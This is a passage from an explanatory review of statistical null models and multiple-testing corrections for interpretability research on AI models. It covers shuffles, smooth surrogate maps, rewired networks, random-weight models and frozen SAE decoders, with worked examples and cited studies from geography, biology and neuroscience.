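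The steps that turn data into a network can also create communities. Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, examined Mapper, an algorithm that summarises a large dataset as a network. Mapper sorts the data points along one or two chosen dimensions, divides them into overlapping slices and clusters the points in each slice. It then makes each cluster a node and links any two nodes that share a data point. Researchers have interpreted communities in such networks as subtypes of cancer, among other things.

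Topaz reanalysed the activity of 1,500 genes in 336 breast cancer samples. The resulting network had six communities and a modularity of 0.648. Topaz also generated 200 artificial datasets from a single bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real data, but no subtypes. Their networks averaged 5.6 communities and a modularity of 0.655. If some variables are correlated, the cloud of data points is longer in some directions than others. Points at opposite ends fall into different slices and then into different communities, even if there is no gap between them.

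The communities in the cancer data differed in average gene activity by far more than random groups of the same sizes, but the communities in the artificial data differed about as much. The same was true of three other datasets, on votes in the US Congress, basketball players and brain tumours, once Topaz had excluded communities with a single member.

The groups may still be real. In the voting data, the communities closely matched Democrats, Republicans and a few moderates between them. A divide between two parties produces correlations between votes, and the artificial data reproduce these correlations. When Topaz simulated data containing two groups with different averages, the test detected them in at most 6.5% of runs, about as often as it would by chance. It also gave false positives in 79.5% of runs on data that had many extreme values but no groups.

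SAE features do not follow a bell-shaped distribution either, so the same test on feature values could easily report groups that do not exist.

### Assortativity in networks with hubs

The degree assortativity coefficient compares how many links connected nodes have. Litvak and van der Hofstad showed in *Uncovering disassortativity in large scale-free networks* (2013) that it depends on network size when a few nodes, called hubs, have very many links. The coefficient should be clearly negative if hubs link mainly to nodes with few links, but it moves towards 0 as the network grows.

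A simple family of networks shows the effect. Every link joins a hub to a node that has no other links, so the pattern of linking is the same in every network. Larger networks have more hubs, and their largest hubs have more links.

| Hubs in the network | Links | Assortativity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with 10 links, 1 with 100 | 300 | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| 400 with 10, 20 with 100, 1 with 1,000 | 7,000 | −0.12 | −0.88 |
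| 8,000 with 10, 400 with 100, 20 with 1,000, 1 with 10,000 | 150,000 | −0.05 | −0.88 |

The largest hubs dominate the variance in the coefficient's denominator, and this variance grows faster than the covariance in the numerator. Someone who saw only the last coefficient would conclude that hubs hardly avoid each other, although no hub in the network links to another. Litvak and van der Hofstad recommend correlating degree ranks instead, which limits the influence of the largest hubs. With this measure, they found much stronger negative dependence in networks of web pages than earlier researchers had reported.

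Networks of SAE features can also have hubs, because some features fire on a large share of all text. If a dictionary of 65,000 features has an assortativity closer to 0 than one of 16,000, the difference may come from size alone.

### Friends who resemble each other

In 2007, Christakis and Fowler reported that obesity appeared to spread between friends. They analysed social ties among 12,067 people in the Framingham Heart Study, which had followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. A person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend had become obese in the same period.

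Influence is one explanation, but people also choose friends who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. Suppose half of a population loves risk. Over several years, 60% of the risk-lovers take up smoking, compared with 10% of everyone else, and nobody influences anybody. If 80% of friendships join people of the same type, 46% of people whose friend took up smoking also take it up, compared with 29% of people whose friend did not. Knowing who started first does not help distinguish influence from homophily, because a friend who started early is still more likely to be a risk-lover.

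In *Homophily and contagion are generically confounded in observational social network studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed that this problem is general. Researchers cannot separate influence from the choice of friends unless they have measured the traits that lead people to become friends, or make strong assumptions about how the process works. Christakis and Fowler had pointed to an asymmetry, in which people's weight followed that of the friends they named but not that of people who named them without being named in return. Shalizi and Thomas gave an example in which such an asymmetry arises without influence.

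In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied the usual methods for detecting network effects to traits that friends are unlikely to pass on. Their data covered several thousand American adolescents, each paired with a friend. A teenager's odds of acne were 1.62 times as high if the friend had acne, and the odds of headaches were 1.47 times as high if the friend had headaches. Height appeared to be contagious too, with each extra centimetre in a friend's height associated with about a fifth of a centimetre in the teenager's. After adjustment for shared surroundings, the effects were smaller and no longer significant. Even before that adjustment, the 95% intervals for acne and headaches included an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect, so height is the most convincing of the three examples.

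These criticisms do not rule out that obesity spreads between friends. VanderWeele (2011) calculated how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to affect both friendship and health to explain the published results. He judged the findings on obesity and smoking fairly robust, and those on happiness and loneliness less so.

Links between features in neighbouring layers of a model are ambiguous in the same way, since one feature may drive the other or both may respond to the same words. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over sociologists because they can change one feature and see whether the other changes too. They can also copy the test with height. If a statistic suggests that a model's features encode trade between countries, they could check whether it gives the same result for a network that links countries with similar-sounding names.

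Social ties among participants can cause false results even in research unrelated to friendship. Lee and Ogburn point out in *Network dependence can lead to spurious associations and invalid inference* that thousands of medical papers have used data from the Framingham Heart Study, often treating the participants as independent although many were relatives or friends. Suppose 1,000 people belong to 100 circles of ten, and two unrelated measurements each have a correlation of 0.5 between members of the same circle. The variance of the correlation between the measurements is 1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.25, times what an ordinary test assumes, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 28%.

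To check for such dependence, Lee and Ogburn adapted Moran's I, using social ties instead of distances for the weights matrix. They found signs of dependence in some of the published analyses they re-examined, including work on heart disease. The p-values in those analyses may be too small, but this does not prove that any particular association is false. The same check works for a network of concepts if the researcher applies it to the residuals, as Kelly did with the persistence studies.

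## What should the observed value be compared with?

Many of the errors in geography, biology and neuroscience came from comparing a correctly calculated statistic with the wrong null model. For example, shuffling values among towns removes the smoothness of the map along with any link to temperature. A null model keeps some properties of the data and randomizes the rest, so a significant result means only that the kept properties do not account for the observed value. The main options are to shuffle the labels, generate equally smooth maps, simulate traits along a tree, rewire a network, or replace part of the model with random numbers.

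### Shuffling the labels

A free shuffle is valid under a condition called exchangeability: if the null hypothesis is true, every reassignment of the values must be as probable as the real one. For two sets of measurements X and Y on the same items, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write the condition as

P(X, Y) = P(X, π(Y))

for every permutation π of the items. If it holds, the permutation test's false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level for any statistic and any number of items.

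The condition holds when we test whether a feature has any spatial pattern. It generally fails when we test whether a smooth feature is related to temperature, because the shuffled maps are not smooth, which makes them much less probable than the real one.

When the dependence comes from known groups, a restricted shuffle can preserve it. Suppose the six towns on the road, with values 1 to 6 in order, belong to two provinces of three towns each. Their Moran's I was 0.6, and 16 of the 720 possible orderings scored at least as high, giving a p-value of 0.022. If towns may swap values only within their own province, there are 36 orderings, and 8 of them score 0.6 or more, so the p-value rises to 0.22. The free shuffle detected a difference between the provinces, but there is little evidence of a pattern within them.

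The same procedure would work for the place names that De Sabbata and colleagues gave to Mistral. Shuffling the roughly 90 Italian places within each province would hold constant the average effect of the province name in the prompts. If a unit's Moran's I were still higher than in nearly all the shuffles, the unit's values would have to vary geographically within provinces.

### Shuffled pairs and the similarity of models

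Gröger and colleagues used shuffling to re-examine a prominent claim about AI models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. To test it, researchers give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then measure whether both models treat the same items as similar. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

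CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per item and each column's average subtracted. The norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Like the Mantel correlation, CKA compares two tables of similarity between items. Its maximum is 1, but it is not 0 for unrelated models.

If both sets of activations are pure noise, with d numbers for each of n items, CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 items, that is 0.5 when d is 1,024 and 0.89 when d is 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but wider models still get higher scores by chance. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That match is chosen from 144 pairs of layers for two 12-layer models and from 1,024 pairs for two 32-layer models.

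To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions relative to the pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the best match again. After many shuffles, they take the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the observed score, or 0 if s is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, which by chance would be 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. The correlation between this share and performance stayed near 0.85 after calibration. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but after calibration there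 was no sign that they agreed on the distances between them.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the Platonic hypothesis requires a much stronger form of agreement than the overlap of neighbours researchers had offered as evidence for it.

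Even the surviving result may reflect fairly coarse agreement. Suppose the images covered 20 subjects, such as churches and footballers, with about 51 images each. Two models that recognised only the subject and otherwise chose neighbours at random would share about 20% of their neighbours, far more than 1%. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need restricted shuffles. Shuffling captions within each subject would show whether the models agree on anything finer than the subject.

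### Equally smooth maps

Comparing a feature with temperature requires surrogate maps, which are artificial maps as smooth as the real one but unrelated to the other variable. Neuroscientists have developed several ways to make them.

One option is to compare the observed value with values computed on randomly rotated maps. *Aging and metabolism contribute separately to brain–body health* projected brain regions onto a sphere, turned them by a random angle and gave each original region the value of the nearest rotated one, repeating this 1,000 times. Rotation keeps the values and nearly all the relations between neighbours. However, the medial wall of the sphere has no cortex, and rotation moves this gap into places where data should be. The oceans would cause the same problem on a globe, since a country such as Italy would usually land in the sea when rotated.

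Variogram matching works for a map of any shape. The researcher shuffles the values, smooths them by averaging nearby ones, and rescales the result until its semivariogram is close to the original's. A semivariogram is a curve showing how much values differ at each distance. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* that this method assumes the same kind of smoothness everywhere. A feature that varies sharply around Naples but hardly at all in the Alps would violate that assumption.

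Moran spectral randomisation starts from the weights matrix. The researcher subtracts the row and column averages, then computes the matrix's eigenvectors, which are uncorrelated patterns ranging from broad gradients to rapid alternation. Any map is a constant plus a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. The method randomly flips the signs of the coefficients, or rotates them in pairs, and adds the patterns up again to make a new map. Flipping signs keeps each pattern's strength, so Moran's I stays exactly the same.

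For the towns with values 1 to 6, only three patterns have non-zero weights. Flipping one of them gives the values 2.6, 1.3, 1.8, 5.2, 5.7 and 4.4, which look different but also have a Moran's I of 0.6. The three signs allow only eight maps. The broad gradient is by far the strongest pattern, so every surrogate has a correlation of at least 0.72, positive or negative, with the original. A variable that rises along the road has a perfect correlation with both the original and its mirror image, so its p-value cannot fall below 2/8. A feature that rises steadily from one end of Italy to the other would pose nearly the same problem, because such a map contains few independent comparisons.

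*BrainSpace*, a software toolbox for comparing brain maps, recommends rotation when the data cover most of a sphere and Moran spectral randomisation otherwise. Towns in one country cover only a small part of the globe, so the choice is between Moran spectral randomisation and variogram matching.

Markello and Misic (2021) tested ten published methods on simulated brain maps and two real datasets. Free shuffling consistently produced too many false positives. Methods that preserve the maps' smoothness produced fewer, but still too many. For very smooth maps, Koussis and colleagues put the false positive rates of rotation and variogram matching at 2 to 10 times the expected level, which would be 10 to 50% at the usual 5% threshold.

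Koussis and colleagues developed an alternative called eigenstrapping. It also breaks a map into patterns, but it derives them from the shape of the brain's surface and groups those with similar wavelengths. Random rotations within each group change where the high and low values lie but keep the amount of variation at each wavelength. In their simulations, the false-positive rate was close to the intended level over a wide range of map smoothness.

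Smooth surrogates are unsuitable for testing whether a feature has any spatial pattern. If every surrogate has the same Moran's I as the real map, the p-value is always 1.

Smooth surrogates are also useful for networks whose nodes have locations. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* studies whether connected brain regions have similar microscopic structure. Nearby regions tend to be both connected and similar, so a free shuffle would be misleading. The paper instead compares the observed values with those from 10,000 surrogate attributes that are as smooth as the real ones. The same approach would suit a test of whether a place-name feature follows railway links, which mostly join nearby towns.

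### Traits simulated along a tree

For species and languages, a simulated trait serves the same purpose as a smooth surrogate map. The researcher starts with an arbitrary value at the root of the tree and, for each branch, draws a random number from a normal distribution with variance proportional to the branch's length. A species' value is the root value plus the numbers on the branches leading to it. Repeating this 999 times shows what values a statistic takes when a trait drifts along the tree and nothing else affects it.

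Suppose 40 species form two groups of 20, as in Felsenstein's example, and the members of each group share the first 80% of their history. The correlation between two unrelated drifting traits then falls outside the ordinary threshold of ±0.31 more than half the time. When the observed correlation is compared with correlations between simulated drifting traits, it has to reach about ±0.8 to be significant at the 5% level.

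The same simulations give a different test of phylogenetic signal. Comparing Blomberg's K with its values after free shuffling tests whether relatives resemble each other at all, while comparing it with its values for the simulated traits tests whether they resemble each other more or less than drift would produce.

The result depends on the simulated process. If a feature follows the tree only weakly, simulating full drift gives relatives traits that are too similar. A researcher can reduce this problem by estimating Pagel's lambda for the feature and simulating that degree of resemblance, much as variogram matching copies a map's smoothness. Drift also rarely produces one large, sudden change, so this null model does not solve the problem of single events, such as the origin of mammals.

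### Rewired networks

To test a claim about a network, the researcher can keep the nodes and randomise the links. *Null models in network neuroscience*, a review of these methods, places the methods on a spectrum from liberal ones, which keep few properties of the real network, to conservative ones, which keep many. The shuffled weights that Filan and colleagues used for image classifiers are near the liberal end.

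The standard rewiring procedure picks two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. It skips any swap that would link a node to itself or duplicate an existing link. After many swaps, each node has as many links as before but mostly different neighbours, so a feature network keeps its hubs.

The researcher can also preserve the effect of distance by accepting a swap only if the new links are about as long as the old ones. To preserve the effect of a covariate, such as how often each feature fires, the researcher accepts only swaps that keep the same number of links between rare features, between common features, and between the two groups.

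These extra conditions can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 100 towns lie on a ring road, and each has a link to the two nearest towns on either side. Two towns linked to the same third town have a 50% chance of being linked to each other. Rewiring that keeps only the number of links per town lowers this to about 2%, so the real network looks unusually clustered. Rewiring that also keeps the length of each link can't change the network, because every pair of towns at those distances already has a link. Distance then accounts for all the clustering.

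A conservative null model can also hide a real effect. If two SAE features have similar directions because they represent related concepts, comparing the observed value with a rewiring that keeps that similarity will remove part of the structure the researcher wants to detect.

Rewiring is less suitable when the links come from correlations, because it breaks up the clustering that correlations produce by themselves. Randomising the underlying data and rebuilding the network is safer, as Topaz did with the artificial cancer samples.

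### Models with random weights

All these procedures leave the AI model unchanged. To find out whether training produced a pattern, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on an untrained model.

The idea has a well-known precedent in brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis without correction for the number of tests, they found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They randomized all its weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a probe on the activations. The probe predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance.

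Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same interpretability method to many randomised copies of the model and calculating the p-value as in a permutation test, with the copies in place of the shuffles. They used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21 (about 0.048), and a result was significant at the 5% level only if the trained model scored better than every copy.

On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than the randomised copies. With only 20 copies, this is weak evidence that training made no difference, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. For recognising parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were significantly better than the randomised copies. Méloux and colleagues also probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the coordinates of places. They kept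 the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word piece at the input) and randomised the layers above. The final layers of the trained model were significantly better than the random ones, which is some evidence that those layers add location information beyond what the embeddings provide.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same comparison for SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. In a third, they used the models' original weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers for every word piece, so that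 the same word piece had a different input each time it appeared.

They trained an SAE on each version and sampled 100 features from it. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text on which the feature fired. It then used the description to judge whether the feature fires on marked words in other examples. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

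The features differed, however. In the random models, a feature typically fired on one or a few word pieces. In the trained model, features fired on a wider range of word pieces in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. A description such as "fires on the word *Wales*" is easy to write and check, so a high score does not show that a feature is abstract or that the model learned it.

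### What a random network keeps

A match with a random network does not prove that a finding is empty, because random networks preserve real structure in their inputs. Heap and colleagues show this for the simplest case. Suppose each input x is a combination of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

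Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few components are still active, and an SAE may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they don't determine which effect explains their results.

A randomised Mistral would probably still have a direction for the word "Wales". The direction's values would form a compact cluster on the map and have a high Moran's I. That would be evidence against the claim that training created the pattern, but the pattern would still be real and the feature would still detect the word.

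How much a random network preserves also depends on the data. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that individual words are rare and already match concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single part of the input.

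### SAEs with random parts

Randomising the SAE instead of the model keeps the trained model's activations and tests whether the directions or firing patterns that the SAE learned improve its scores.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well even when most of its features are wrong.

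For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues restricted what parts of the SAE could learn. A frozen decoder keeps a random dictionary throughout training. In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each feature fires are random rather than learned. A "soft-frozen" decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives their results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

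| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature as a probe | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test changes feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving others alone. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe and check the features, much as Heap and colleagues did. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

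Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest in probing and the soft-frozen decoder in editing. Across the layers, models and SAE types they tested, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

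The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so each feature can turn a long way towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 may be enough to score well.

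The frozen decoder is a cleaner test. On this layer, it shows that learning the dictionary improves the editing score but adds little to probing accuracy. The frozen decoder's probing accuracy is 0.69, close to the trained SAE's 0.72, while guessing would give 0.5. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will separate two categories by luck. In the editing test, the frozen decoder scores only 0.55, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the intended fact but leave every other fact alone.

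In the satellite study by Benson and colleagues, frozen decoders matched trained SAEs on Moran's I, as they did on the probing score. An SAE's spatial score is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the researcher also reports a frozen decoder's score.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the slope of a regression line. Before the analysis, researchers would specify the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they would accept, and how they would measure its errors. Afterwards, they would report a range of explanations compatible with the data instead of only the best one.

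Suppose a researcher asks how the model's answers change when the southern-Italy feature is suppressed. The feature might be a detector for southern regions, a detector for certain province names, or a direction that tracks latitude. If all three explanations predict the same changes for every town tested, the data cannot identify the right one, and a smaller p-value against random networks will not help. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Méloux and colleagues argue that it affects most common interpretability methods and explains why their results often vary with small changes in the analysis. The remedy is to add questions for which the explanations predict different answers, such as what happens with a southern town when the prompt leaves out its province.

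### Matching the null model to the claim

| Claim | Suitable null model | What rejection shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature follows a map, tree or network | Shuffle its values freely among the items | Related items have more similar values than chance would produce | The cause, including words repeated in the prompts |
| It does so within provinces or language families | Shuffle values only within each group | Differences between groups do not account for the whole pattern | Finer causes, such as local spelling |
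| It matches another map, such as temperature | Equally smooth surrogate maps | The match is closer than unrelated smooth maps usually produce | A third variable that affects both |
| It matches a trait of the species | Traits simulated along the tree | The match is closer than drift usually produces | Single events, and whether drift is a fair model |
| A concept network has groups | Rewire links, keeping each node's number of links and, if relevant, distance or firing rate | Those properties do not account for the grouping | Any property that the rewiring did not keep |
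| Two models represent items similarly | Shuffle the pairing of items and repeat the search over layers | The models agree more than chance would produce | Whether they agree on more than broad subjects |
| Training produced the pattern | The same analysis on models with random weights | Training strengthened the pattern | What the model learned, and whether it uses it |
| The SAE's learned dictionary matters | An SAE with a frozen random decoder | Learning the dictionary improved the score | Whether its features are the ones the model uses |

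## How should thousands of features be tested at once?

A threshold of p < 0.01 lets through 1% of the features that have no pattern, so testing thousands of features will nearly always produce some false positives. De Sabbata and colleagues tested 12,288 units in three areas. If none of the units had a spatial pattern and the null model were right, about 123 would have p-values below 0.01 in any one area, and about 365 in at least one of the three. The researchers found 1,841, which is more than the number of tests can explain.

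A count like this can still result from a wrong null model, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix the model. Suppose a researcher correlates 10,000 smooth features with temperature across 100 towns. None of the features is related to temperature, and the towns carry only as much information as ten independent ones. A strict (Bonferroni) correction that treats the towns as independent would require a correlation beyond about ±0.44. With ten independent towns, a correlation that large occurs by chance about a fifth of the time, so about 2,000 of the features would pass.

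*Spatial Autocorrelation Aware Resampling Improves Cell-Cell Interaction Inference in Spatial Transcriptomics Data* (Khatri, Newton and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure in simulated pairs of unrelated genes. When both genes had an autocorrelation of at least 0.4, free shuffling gave at least 20% false positives instead of 5%. Moran spectral randomisation, which preserves each gene's smoothness, gave at most about 6%.

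Méloux and colleagues make the same distinction for interpretability. They expect correcting for multiple tests to remove the weak correlations with sentiment that they found in their randomised BERT, but not effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

### Which errors to limit

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten features and an overall level of 0.05, a feature needs a p-value of at most 0.005. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%, no matter how the features depend on one another.

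A researcher who screens thousands of features may accept a few false positives among hundreds of real findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported features. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

and reports the first k features, where q is the chosen rate. The table applies this to ten p-values with q = 0.05, and adds the limits of the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version for dependent tests.

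| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.270 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

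Without a correction, six features pass at 0.05. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the feature with the third-smallest p-value, even though that p-value is above its own limit, because the fifth-smallest is below its limit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under many forms of positive dependence, as Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten features and about 11 for 32,768. Only one feature in the table passes it, fewer than pass Bonferroni, because it can pass more features than Bonferroni only when many p-values are small.

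The false discovery rate is also an average over many possible studies. SAE features that fire together tend to produce false positives together, so one study may have no false positives and another may have a hundred.

### One shuffle for all the features

A permutation test on the largest statistic accounts for such dependence without modelling it. The researcher shuffles the places, applies the same shuffle to every feature, computes Moran's I for each and records only the highest value. After 999 repetitions, a feature is significant at the 5% level if its real score is above about 95% of the recorded maxima. As with Bonferroni, the probability of any false positive is then at most 5%.

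The shuffle keeps each place's feature values together, so features that resemble each other still do afterwards. Suppose 10,000 features were copies of 100 independent patterns. A threshold for 10,000 independent features would lie about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, but the largest-statistic test would lower it to about 3.3. If some features' scores vary more than others under shuffling, the researcher should first put all the scores on a common scale, because otherwise the most variable features set the threshold for the rest.

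### Three million shuffles

The test also avoids the need for millions of shuffles per feature. After K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). A Bonferroni correction at 0.01 over the 32,768 features of the place-name SAE requires a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, so each feature would need nearly 3.3 million shuffles. The whole dictionary would need 107 billion calculations of Moran's I.

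Testing fewer features reduces the number of shuffles needed. Only about 154 of the SAE's features were ever non-zero, and a Bonferroni correction over those requires about 15,400 shuffles. Leaving out the others does not bias the test, because the selection does not depend on where the places are. Shuffling places does not change how many of a feature's values are zero.

*Spatial isoform sequencing at single-cell resolution reveals cell-type-specific spatial isoform variability* takes this approach with isoforms, the different versions of a gene's product. It excludes, among others, isoforms present in fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the cells tested. It then runs 100,000 shuffles and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

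The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni when there are many real findings, because its p-value cutoff rises with rank. With too few shuffles, however, it can miss every finding. After 100 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.0099. If there are 10,000 features and q is 0.05, nearly 2,000 of them must reach that minimum before the procedure reports any.

A common shortcut is to estimate the mean and standard deviation of Moran's I from a small number of shuffles, then read the p-value off a normal curve. *Mapping disease critical spatially variable gene programs by integrating spatial transcriptomics* does this with 100 shuffles. For sparse features, the resulting p-value can be far too small. Suppose a feature is active at only two of 10,000 places, and each place has eight neighbours. In about 1 shuffle in 1,250, the two active places are adjacent and Moran's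 I is 0.125. That is about 35 standard deviations above the mean, so the normal curve gives a p-value of practically zero when the true value is 0.0008. Among 5,000 such features, about four would look extremely significant by chance.

Better approximations take the shape of the distribution into account. In *Multi-scale spatial testing recovers gene programs missed by existing detection methods*, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2026) correct their approximation for the extreme values that sparse data produce. On simulated data in which 50 to 95% of values were zero, their test had false-positive rates of 4.8 to 6.4% at the 5% level.

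### A test for every place on every map

Local Moran's I tests each feature at every place. For 154 live features and 20,343 places, that is more than 3 million tests, of which about 31,000 would give p < 0.01 by chance. De Sabbata and colleagues drew their local clusters at p < 0.01 and do not mention a correction. At that threshold, even a feature with no pattern would have about 200 significant places. Some would form small patches, because neighbouring places share many of their neighbours and so have similar local scores.

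Caldas de Castro and Singer (2006) compared corrections for local statistics on real and simulated maps. Without a correction, false clusters were likely to appear, while strict corrections such as Bonferroni missed much of the true clustering. They recommended controlling the false discovery rate.

This works well for large regions. With 20,343 places, 999 shuffles and q = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reports nothing unless at least 407 places reach the lowest possible p-value. A feature for southern Italy could easily meet that requirement, but one for a single city would need many more shuffles.

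### Genes on a slice of tissue

The closest existing practice is spatial transcriptomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at many spots on a slice of tissue. Biologists screen for genes whose activity varies by location, just as an interpretability researcher might screen features on a map. They have compared more than a dozen methods on data for which the right answer is known.

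In *Evaluating spatially variable gene detection methods for spatial transcriptomics data*, Chen, Kim and Yang (2024) compared eight methods. On nine simulated datasets, Moran's I had one of the highest false discovery rates, even after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For most methods, the corrected p-values did not match the true rate of false discoveries. On many of the real datasets, almost no gene was significant under all eight methods.

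*Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Feature Selection in Large Scale Spatial Omics* reports that two methods selected entirely different genes from the same tissue sample. SPARK-X selected 1,157 genes, and Sepal selected 69.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 14 methods in *Systematic benchmarking of computational methods to identify spatially variable genes*. When they shuffled the spots of a real dataset, so that no gene had a spatial pattern, only SPARK-X and its predecessor SPARK gave accurate p-values. Moran's I gave too many false positives but ranked genes well. On 50 simulated datasets, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.76 with the true ranking, the fourth-best result, compared with 0.88 for SPARK-X. Moran's I came third overall and was the best at choosing genes for dividing tissue into regions.

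Yang and colleagues found that Moran's I had a false-positive rate of 9.5 to 9.9% at the 5% level on shuffled spots. This is surprising because shuffled spots meet the assumption of a permutation test, so the fault must lie in how the software calculates the p-values, not in Moran's I itself. The rate is roughly what a one-sided test produces if the software sets the direction from the data. In the same simulations, SPARK-X produced no false positives, which suggests that it is too conservative on sparse data. It also detected fewer than 1% of the genes active only in small hotspots.

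SAE features are usually sparse too, so researchers should run their whole procedure on shuffled places and count the false positives before trusting its p-values. Li and colleagues recommend taking a fixed number of top-ranked genes instead, such as 2,000. This is reasonable for choosing what to study next, but it selects 2,000 genes even when none of them has a pattern.

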